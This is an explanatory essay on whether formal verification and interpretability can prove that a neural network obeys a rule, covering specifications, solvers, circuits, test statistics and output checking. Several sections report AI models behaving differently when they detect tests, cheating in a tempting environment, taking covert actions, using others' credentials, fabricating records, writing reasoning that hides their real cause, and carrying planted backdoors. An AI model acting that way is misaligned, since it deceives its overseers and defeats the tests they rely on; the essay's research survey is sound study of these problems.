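# Can neural activations be turned into logical proofs that a model complies with a rule?

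## What would it mean to prove that a neural network complies with a rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and returns another list of numbers. In a language model, both lists represent text. An automated training process sets the constants, so an engineer cannot read them like source code to see what the network will do. People therefore usually check whether a network obeys a rule by running it on many examples. A proof of compliance would start from the constants and show that the network obeys the rule for every input the rule covers.

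Arguments of this kind already exist for ordinary programs, in a field called formal verification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the field to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program always halts and returns the factorial of its input. Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a small result about each, and combined the results. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how they interact. The two fields could in principle be combined. If the numbers inside a network amounted to statements, and if later statements followed logically from earlier ones, then an interpretation of the network's internals might also be a proof about its behaviour. Judging whether that is realistic requires some concepts from both fields, which are easier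 to follow with an example rule, such as that a closing quotation mark must match the opening one.

### From tokens to activations

Albarghouthi's first example of a network computes 2x + 1 at an inner node, then returns that value if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). The 2 and the 1 are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training (specialists call the added 1 a bias). If x is 3, the inner node holds 7. That 7 is an activation, and a different x would produce a different one. In larger networks, an activation is usually a vector, an ordered list of numbers that some part of the network computes for a given input.

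Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table of weights assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a larger version of the plain network described above). Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of the earlier layers. The paper calls this sum the residual stream. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another's, whereas the MLP works on each position separately.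 After the last layer, a final table of weights, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next.

In the fragment `print("hello`, the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of `hello`, which carries no information about which quotation mark opened the string. To give the correct closing mark the higher score, the network needs an attention head to move that information from the earlier position.

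A model's activations contain many numbers, even for a short text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights, 36 layers, a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the larger of these two openly available models. Recording the residual stream once after each layer gives 103,680 numbers for a single token and about 104 million for a text of a thousand tokens, not counting the values computed inside the layers. The same count is more than four times as high for the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion weights, 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

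An activation trajectory is the sequence of activations a network passes through. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) writes it as (h₁(x), …, h_L(x)), the activations at layers 1 to L for the input x. This trajectory runs across layers and has the same length for every input. A language model also produces a trajectory across tokens, because it generates one token at a time, adding each to the input and running the network again. The trajectory across tokens has no fixed length, and it can differ between two responses to the same prompt because the software around the network often picks the next token at random, weighted by the network's scores. The quotation-mark rule avoids both complications because it concerns the scores from a single run of the network.

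### What a rule has to look like

Nobody can prove that a network is "good with quotation marks". A provable rule needs a specification, which is a statement precise enough that every pair of input and output either satisfies it or breaks it. The usual form appears in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), a review of a contest between verification programs:

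for every input x, if x meets the input condition, then f(x) meets the output condition.

Albarghouthi calls the two halves the precondition and the postcondition, and points out that properties of this form describe a network's inputs and outputs without specifying how it computes one from the other.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, turned the quotation-mark rule into a task on Python code. Each input contains a string that opens with a single or double quote, and the model must predict which of the two marks closes it. The examples differ only in the opening mark. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, writes the same sort of task as a specification. The specification consists of a declared domain D (an exact list of permitted prompts), two candidate tokens (the single and the double quote), and a short reference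 program P that returns the right mark for each prompt. The network's decision on a prompt x is whichever candidate gets the higher score. The rule then becomes the condition that the network's decision equals P(x) for every x in D.

This specification is much narrower than the English sentence it came from. It covers apostrophes and nested quotations only if D includes prompts containing them. Because it compares only two tokens, a network could give a comma the highest score and still comply, as long as it scored the right quotation mark above the wrong one. Somani says this explicitly and makes no claim about the full vocabulary.

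Some rules about text can be written in symbols with little loss of meaning. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses linear temporal logic, a notation for describing the order in which things occur. A condition such as "an a stands before every b" becomes a formula that a given string either satisfies or fails. Other rules are hard to formalise. Albarghouthi notes that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly, so verification has to settle for particular properties that people can define. He sides with those in his field who think specifying is harder than verifying. It is hard to see what D and P would be for a rule like "do not mislead the user", and better proof methods would not define them.

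A single prompt in D on which the wrong mark scores higher is a counterexample, and it is enough to show that the network breaks the rule. A thousand correct answers don't prove that it complies if other prompts in D remain unchecked. In one of Somani's experiments, a stripped-down part of a network about the size of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) chose the right mark on 511 of 512 fresh prompts. Its accuracy was 99.8 per cent, but the one error disproves the claim that it chooses the right mark on all of those prompts.

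Testing can prove that a network complies with a rule if it covers every possible input. Somani's smallest model has only 128 possible inputs for the quotation task, so running all of them shows whether it always chooses correctly. With the vocabulary of OpenAI's model, there are about 10⁵³ different ten-token prompts, which is far too many to test. Beyond toy domains, a proof therefore has to cover inputs that nobody has run.

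### Entailment, derivation and soundness

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. For a network, the premises are the input condition and the equations that define the network, with its actual weights filled in. The conclusion is the output condition. A network complies with its specification exactly when this entailment holds. That depends on the weights, and the network may comply without anyone knowing.

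A proof that a network meets a specification is a derivation, a finite list of steps from the premises to the conclusion, each justified by a fixed inference rule. For example, take the toy network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) and the specification that f(x) is at most 3 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Since x is at most 1, 2x is at most 2, so 2x + 1 is at most 3. Both 0 and 2x + 1 are then at most 3, so the larger of them is too. This proves the specification for infinitely many inputs without running the network. For ordinary programs, Hoare logic (a system from 1969) provides deduction rules for statements made up of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. Albarghouthi's notation for specifications closely resembles these statements.

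A set of derivation rules is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it derives everything they entail. The same terms apply to verifiers, the programs that search for proofs about networks. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. In the simpler definitions of *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a sound verifier never passes a network that can do the undesired thing, and a complete one raises no false alarms.

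The two properties are not equally important here. A proof from an unsound method is worth little, since the conclusion might be false anyway. An incomplete method merely fails to prove some things that are true. Suppose a verifier tracks only the lowest and highest value each node can take, and suppose two nodes both copy an input between 0 and 1 while the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but the verifier, having lost track of the fact that the copies are equal, can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. It would fail to prove that the output stays below one half, and it would still be sound. (So would a verifier that answered "don't know" to every question, which is why soundness alone is faint praise.)

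For anything larger than a toy example, software has to find the derivation. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, and returns an example if they can. To check the quotation-mark rule, Somani's direct method gives the solver the equations of the network component under study and the negation of the rule. The solver then in effect searches for a prompt in D that gets the wrong mark, and returns it as a counterexample if one exists. If the constraints have no solution, the rule holds throughout D. Somani's proofs apply only to a copy of the computation in exact arithmetic, because the solver works in exact arithmetic while the chips that run networks round their numbers. Separate numerical checks connect the copy to the running program.

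### Circuits and faithfulness

A solver treats each activation as an unknown in a system of equations, regardless of what the activation means. The idea that an activation might amount to a statement, such as "this string opened with a double quote", comes from interpretability research. The basic unit in that field is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who isolate it, produces a particular behaviour.

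Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of the weights forced to zero, which leaves each component with few connections. In one of these models they isolated an unusually legible circuit for closing strings, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of quote, so it acts as a detector. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text, where its sign raises the score of the matching mark. Put into words, this sounds much like a small argument: there is an opening mark here, it is a double quote, so a double quote closes the string. But a sensible description of each number does not by itself make the computation a derivation.

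Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means switching off a component or replacing its activation to see what depends on it. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists zero, the average value and a value resampled from elsewhere as the usual replacements. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit at its average, the model still closed strings correctly to within a set error. Deleting only the circuit's few nodes did severe damage.

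Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit matches what the whole network computes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures it as the probability that the circuit alone gives to a target word divided by the probability that the full model gives to it. On one prompt, a circuit of 11 neurons reached 0.95, and switching off those 11 in the full model cut the word's probability to a fifth. These figures depend on how neurons are ablated (switched off), and Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

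For a proof, a ratio of 0.95 is the wrong kind of object altogether. Somani's condition for a circuit that stands in for the full model is that the two make the same decision on every x in D, which is again a universal statement and again open to refutation by a single prompt. The condition matters because proofs about circuits are easier to get than proofs about whole models. Suppose a solver establishes that the circuit agrees with the reference program P throughout D. If the circuit also agrees with the model throughout D, the two facts together entail that the model follows the rule. Without the second fact, the theorem is about the circuit only, and the model may do something else on the very prompts where it matters. (Somani's own largest verified circuit, over 1,280 prompts, belongs to a network that Somani had first modified for the purpose.)

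### Three things called a proof of compliance

"Proof of compliance" can mean a proof about the model, a proof about one output, or a record of which model ran. A provider can use cryptography to show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, but this kind of record is not discussed further here.

A proof about one output can take very little computation. A few lines of code can scan a finished line of Python and show that its quotation marks match, without any access to the weights. In a more demanding case, a model answers a mathematical question and attaches a formal derivation, which a separate program checks step by step. Both proofs hold however the network arrived at its output, but each covers only that output, so the next one needs its own check. Such checks may be enough for rules whose violation shows in the text, because a filter can withhold whatever fails.

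A proof about the model covers every permitted input, including prompts that no one has yet typed. A specification applies to every input in D, so it requires this kind of proof. The proof no longer applies once someone changes the weights, and it does not cover prompts outside D.

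## Why can test results not establish that a rule always holds?

Running a network on sample prompts and counting the failures gives a statistical estimate of how often the network breaks the rule. More tests cannot turn that estimate into a proof. They help with rare failures, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. They help much less when real inputs differ from the test inputs, when a conclusion depends on many separately tested claims, or when somebody has deliberately hidden the failure.

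### What a clean run of tests is worth

Let p be the unknown probability that a network picks the wrong quotation mark on a prompt drawn at random from some fixed source. If a tester draws n prompts independently, the chance that the network gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is compatible with any p below 1, but a large p would make it a remarkable stroke of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left standing satisfies

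(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million such trials. Somani's stripped-down network got 511 of 512 fresh prompts right. If it had got all 512 right, the bound would have been about 0.6 per cent.

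The 3/n bound holds with only 95 per cent confidence, so a tester who follows this procedure will set it too low up to one time in twenty, usually without knowing when. The bound also stays above zero however many tests are run. If a service answers a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand violations daily.

### The inputs in the test and the inputs in use

The bound applies only to the source of the test prompts. Suppose the network fails on every string with nested quotations and on no others, and that one test prompt in ten million is such a string. A test of three million prompts has about a 74 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case the tester will correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. If a publisher then uses the model on dialogue from novels, where half the strings have nested quotations, the failure rate will be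 one half.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives changes in the input distribution as the main reason to care about failures too rare to sample. In a billion runs, a tester may well never see a failure whose probability is below one in a billion, but that failure can become much more likely when the input distribution changes. A proof that the rule holds for every input in a declared domain D remains valid when the frequencies of inputs within D change, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

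With language models, a test can itself change the inputs, because test prompts often contain cues that ordinary requests lack, such as invented data or an overly convenient obstacle. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this difference in the activations of six openly available models. They computed a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was told it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether this direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, it ranked a randomly chosen conversation and question correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This separation is modest, and it may partly reflect differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and chat.

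In the same study, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. Across prompts, the internal score was almost uncorrelated with the written signs. Reading a model's output is therefore a poor way to find out whether the model has detected test cues.

The evidence is mixed on whether the cues also change behaviour. OpenAI compared six of its models on a test of whether agents respect warnings with roughly matched cases from the logs of Codex, its programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. Their interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most.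 When a model inferred that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so that the warning should be ignored, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time.

The more familiar worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is consistent with this. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 per cent, but reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results, which come from a couple of days' work on mostly one environment, very tentative.

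Better-resourced studies have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut covert actions (withholding or distorting information relevant to the task) by its o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warns that a growing ability to recognise tests may have made the result look better than it was. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker says that covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed the reasoning that mentioned a test. Anthropic similarly suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour and little effect on the rest.

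Some evidence counts against the idea that every test result is a performance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. That finding would not reassure me much if Heidari and colleagues are right that statements and activations are only loosely connected.

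A bound like 3/n assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so even small differences between them matter. A gap of ten percentage points between the two is far larger than a bound of one in a million.

### Adding up probable claims

If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. So even after a million steps, a derivation's conclusion is as certain as its premises. In *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026) prove the two facts behind this for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Adding premises never cancels an entailment, and adding a derived statement to the premises doesn't change which cases satisfy them.

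Their example is a four-by-four sudoku with nine empty cells. The top row already has a 3, and the top-left square has only one free cell below that row, so its 3 must go there. The next deduction relies on that 3, and so on until the board is full. If each of the nine deductions were only 99 per cent reliable, and their errors were independent, the finished board would be right about 91 per cent of the time. For 100 claims, the figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

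Independence is itself an assumption, and often a generous one. If each of the 100 claims fails in 1 per cent of cases, the probability that they all hold can be anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent. It is 99 per cent if they all fail in the same cases, and zero if no two ever fail together, because the failures then cover every case.

In the worst case, claims that are each very probable cannot all be true. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 per cent chance of losing, but one of them must win. The philosopher Henry Kyburg turned this into the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose it is reasonable to accept any claim that is probable enough, and anything that follows from accepted claims. Then it is reasonable to accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, even though we know that one will. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent does not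 avoid the paradox, because it arises again in a lottery with more tickets.

In arguments built from interpretability, small errors in the descriptions of a network's parts can add up. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing strings has 12 nodes. If a researcher's description of each node held on 99 per cent of prompts, all 12 would hold at once on at least 88 per cent, which is tolerable. For an explanation with hundreds of parts, the same calculation would give no guarantee. A tester can avoid this problem by testing the whole network from end to end, where 300 trials without a failure give the same 1 per cent bound however many parts there are. But that test does not use the descriptions of the parts, and its bound covers only the rule tested.

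Goessmann and colleagues also define entailment for probabilistic models. A model entails a statement when the statement's probability under the model is exactly 1. Their models combine hard rules, which no possible case may break, with soft rules, which make some cases more likely than others. They prove that such a model entails a statement if and only if the hard rules alone entail it, no matter how much weight the soft rules have.

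Their bookkeeping example also shows how a hard rule can get into a model. In a set of 20 invoices, exactly one of two accounts is booked every time, while a second rule, linking a feature of the invoice to the first account, holds 18 times. The fitting procedure makes the first rule hard because it has no exceptions in the data, and gives the second a finite weight. The model then entails that no invoice has both accounts booked. This derivation is valid, but its conclusion is certain only because the procedure turned a pattern in 20 invoices into a hard rule. With no exceptions in 20 cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the exception rate is still about 14 per cent.

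### Behaviour that testers cannot find

The failures so far have been accidental, but someone who trains a network can also plant one deliberately and hide it behind a secret phrase. With the vocabulary of OpenAI's open model, the probability that a billion random ten-token prompts would include one particular phrase of that length is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A clever tester might instead hope to find the phrase by following hints in the model's answers.

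*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. Anyone who holds a secret key can then change an input's classification by altering the input slightly. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. If they do, a model can pass every test that anyone could practically run and still break the rule.

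The paper proves that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, certain simple kinds of network can contain a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. This limits proof as well as testing. A sound verifier never certifies a network that has the backdoor. If it were also efficient and certified a fair share of the clean networks, its verdicts would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore nearly always fail to certify networks of these kinds. The theorem shows only that someone could plant such a backdoor, not that ordinary training produces one.

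Hilton describes a version without a saboteur, in which a model checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves normally until then. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice that the details don't fit. Hilton hopes to estimate the chance of such rare failures from the network's internal structure.

### What tests do guarantee

The rule of three is still sound. It is a theorem that holds for any network, whether it has three weights or 1.6 trillion, and nobody needs to understand how the network works to apply it. Formal verification can't yield anything comparable for a network of the larger size. Tests also exercise the system that people will use, including its rounded arithmetic and surrounding software, whereas Somani's proofs concern a copy in exact arithmetic.

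Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, gives a guarantee about the next answer. For example, the method can use 999 prompts with known correct marks, scoring each by how badly the network rated the correct mark. The 990th lowest score becomes the cutoff. For a new prompt, the method outputs every mark whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct mark is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ties aside), so the output contains the correct mark with a probability of at least 99 per cent, however bad the network is. With a bad network, the output will more often include both marks, which doesn't show which one is correct.

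The 99 per cent is an average, though. If nine prompts in ten use double quotes, the method can be right on all of those and on only 90 per cent of those that use single quotes, and still average 99 per cent. Like the rule of three, the figure stops applying when new prompts come from a different source.

Testers can reduce that last weakness by making tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulated deployment predicted how often a model would misbehave after release. The simulation beat a forecast based on the previous model's record in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half. The models also showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use. Eleven comparisons is not many, but this is the right thing to measure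 because the statistical guarantees depend on tests resembling real use.

### What counts as evidence of compliance now

Regulators ask for tests and reasoned judgements about them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help providers show compliance, lists benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and simulations among the acceptable methods. Providers who sign it also write a report justifying their view that the remaining risks are acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk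 assessments and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. None of these documents requires proof that a model obeys a rule on every input.

Developers also rely on testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on evaluations before release and a comparison with Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that exhaustive testing is impossible. The company uses fixed sets of test tasks, observation during training and use, and AI agents that search for failures. According to Infobae, those agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

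Developers also acknowledge that test results are weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

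## Does proving compliance require a logical reading of the network's internals?

Proving compliance does not generally require a logical reading of the network's internals, in which activations count as statements and some follow from others. Neither a specification nor a proof that a network meets it has to mention what any activation means, and Somani's direct method does not use such meanings. The main argument for a logical reading is that people care about some rules they cannot write as a condition on text.

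### Rules with no formula over tokens

The quotation-mark rule is easy to state because the right answer depends only on the characters in the prompt. "Do not reveal personal data" is harder to state. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, and whether someone is identifiable depends on what else a reader can find out. "The dentist on Mill Street" identifies a person in a village with one dentist, but perhaps not in a large city. The string 140387 may be a birthday or a part number. A list of forbidden token sequences can't capture the rule because the same sequence may be personal data only in some situations.

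"Do not deceive the user" is harder still. On most accounts, to deceive someone is to try to make them believe something you take to be false. So the rule refers to what the user will come to believe and to what the model, in whatever sense applies, takes to be true. A false answer consists of the same tokens whether the model gives it by mistake or as a lie.

To turn either rule into a specification, somebody has to replace the vague phrase with a predicate, a condition that is definitely true or false of each case. One option is an external predicate, such as a second network trained on human judgements to score texts for personal data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes specifications of this kind, which use ordinary logic at the top level and neural networks for concepts that are hard to define by hand. A proof could then show that no permitted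 prompt makes the model write a text that the second network scores above some threshold. The proof would be valid, but it would not cover any personal data that the second network misses. The paper also warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises for it.

The other option is an internal predicate, a condition on the activations. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate it with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so specifying the rule directly requires a very detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which they consider difficult for black-box models. This seems to me the best argument for an internal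 reading, because a rule about an internal state is not fully specified until someone defines which activations count as that state.

An internal predicate does not remove the specification problem, though. Suppose researchers find a direction in activation space that seems to indicate that the model represents its own statement as false, and a solver proves that the model never makes a statement while the activation along that direction is high. The theorem covers only the activation along that direction. The claim that the direction indicates disbelief is empirical and rests on experiments with samples, just like the claim that a second network recognises personal data. If the label is wrong on one prompt in a thousand, the model may still lie on that prompt even though the theorem is true.

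### Identical answers from different mechanisms

Two networks could close every string correctly in a set of test files but use different methods. One carries the opening quotation mark forward to the end of the string, as the circuit found by Gao and colleagues does. The other counts quotation marks and closes the string with whichever kind is more common in the file. If each test file uses only one kind, both networks produce the same outputs. But the counting network will fail on a file of double-quoted strings that ends with one single-quoted string, and someone who understood its activations could have predicted that failure.

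This is a good reason for testers to look inside a network, but a much weaker argument that proof requires it. If the declared domain D includes mixed files, a complete verifier will find the counterexample without anyone discovering the counting. If D excludes them, both networks comply, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Some rules that sound like they are about mechanism are actually about behaviour. For example, "The applicant's sex must not affect the decision" can be read as requiring the same decision from two runs that differ only in the applicant's recorded sex. This reading misses indirect clues such as first names, which would need separate comparisons. Computer scientists call conditions on several runs at once hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues include them in what a specification can contain.

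### Written reasoning as a substitute

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in sentences that sometimes follow logically from others. This text could serve as the logical reading in a proof about the model only if the written steps produced the answer.

Experiments have repeatedly found that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. In a common design, the experimenter adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. Models often switch to the hinted answer and write a justification that never mentions the hint. Research on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour, is more encouraging. Written reasoning tends to be informative when the model couldn't do the task without it, and monitors that read it usually catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only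 the final actions. But training a model not to write suspicious reasoning can remove the suspicious sentences while the behaviour continues.

Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence for a monitor, but it can't serve as a premise in a proof about the model because it often, but not always, reflects the model's computation. Proving that the written argument is valid would not prove that the model followed it.

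### Checking each answer with a theorem prover

A checker can ignore the network and examine only its output. This can be simple for code. For ordinary prose, the checker must first translate sentences into formulas, and *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) measured how well this works. Each of its test problems gives some premises in English and a hypothesis. In most of them, the system must answer whether the hypothesis is true, false, or left uncertain by the premises.

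The formulas are in first-order logic, which has symbols for objects, for properties and for "every" and "some". "Every file with a home address must be encrypted" becomes

∀x (HasAddress(x) → MustEncrypt(x)),

and "the payroll file has a home address" becomes HasAddress(payroll). To show that the payroll file must be encrypted, a theorem prover can assume the opposite, ¬MustEncrypt(payroll), and look for a contradiction. Here it substitutes "payroll" for x in the rule, derives MustEncrypt(payroll), and is done. If it can derive neither the hypothesis nor its negation, the answer is "uncertain".

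The simplest design translates the whole problem at once, but a single bad formula can spoil the whole translation. Canoğlu and Qara's method instead has a language model propose a series of short derivations, each citing the premises or earlier derivations it relies on, and give its own verdict on the hypothesis. Software then translates each derivation separately and keeps only those that the prover Prover9 can prove. The method accepts the model's verdict if it is "true" or "false". If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the hypothesis or its negation from the premises and the remaining derivations.

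They ran this with five language models on four sets of problems. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Problem set | Problems | Language model alone, with written reasoning | Whole problem translated | Derivations checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 182 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA (6 to 9 steps) | 210 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter (synthetic) | 225 | 87.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
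| PrOntoQA (true or false only) | 200 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |

The new method also beat its strongest rival by about five points on the two hardest sets. It improves accuracy but does much less to certify answers, because the prover leaves every "true" and "false" from the model unchanged. Prover9 supplied only 378 of the 4,085 final answers, and 52 of those, about one in seven, were wrong even though the prover makes no logical mistakes.

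The fault lay mostly in the translation. In 41 of the 52 cases the formulas contradicted each other, and a prover can derive any statement from a contradiction. One cause was the mistranslation of "either … or". Suppose a bus company charges half fare to anyone who is either a student or a pensioner but not both, and Rosa, who is both, does not pay half fare. If the translator drops "but not both", the formulas imply both that Rosa pays half fare and that she doesn't.

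Translation errors can also make a prover reject valid steps. Prover9 rejected 2.8 per cent of the steps that applied a rule of the form "if A then B" to a known A, but between 21.5 and 28.7 per cent of steps that compressed several inferences or restated something in different words. A filter built this way would hold back a fair number of good answers. These benchmarks are also close to the best case for English text, since they state every relevant premise. For a rule about personal data, the translator would also need to supply the missing facts about who is identifiable.

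The model could write its argument in formal notation itself, so that the argument would not need translating, though the rule still would. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on 15 kinds of task, including writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps. Most of the tasks use a simplified language for natural deduction, a style of proof in which each step follows from earlier ones by a basic rule. A proof checker that forgives minor slips of notation and finds the first real error showed that models often plan a proof well but carry out the individual steps badly. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, scored 6 per cent on one of the harder proof-writing tasks, despite a reported 99.5 per cent on a well-known mathematics exam. The newest models in the study do well on several of the basic tasks,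 but the hardest tasks remain far from solved.

Bad steps slow output checking down but don't make it unsafe, because a sound checker rejects the faulty proof and the model can try again. In the same study, models often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then correctly rejected that step when they saw it alone. This finding matters more for reading logic from activations, because if a model accepts an inference in one context and rejects it in another, it may have no single set of inference rules to read.

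Even a correct check can go out of date. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an AI agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, and then she edits a required field. The record is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but the agent may no longer rely on it. Their framework therefore requires current evidence and authority for each action, as well as a justified claim. The application has to supply the domain knowledge, the interpretation of messages and the policy, and the framework can't verify any of them.

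### Checking actions against a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI is an approach that tries to prove claims about the outcomes of an AI system's actions, which are often what matters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the approach three parts. A world model describes mathematically what follows from the system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. It can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI system.

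This helps with some rules that can't be specified for individual components. Engineers can define a collision by the positions of a car and a person, so they can specify safety for the whole vehicle without specifying the recognition network, which would require a definition nobody can give of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

A world model will be wrong somewhere, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the verifier can take this uncertainty into account. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan proved safe within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, that is about 90 per cent. The formula is sound, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and it is hard to see how they could do so for the behaviour of people or economies.

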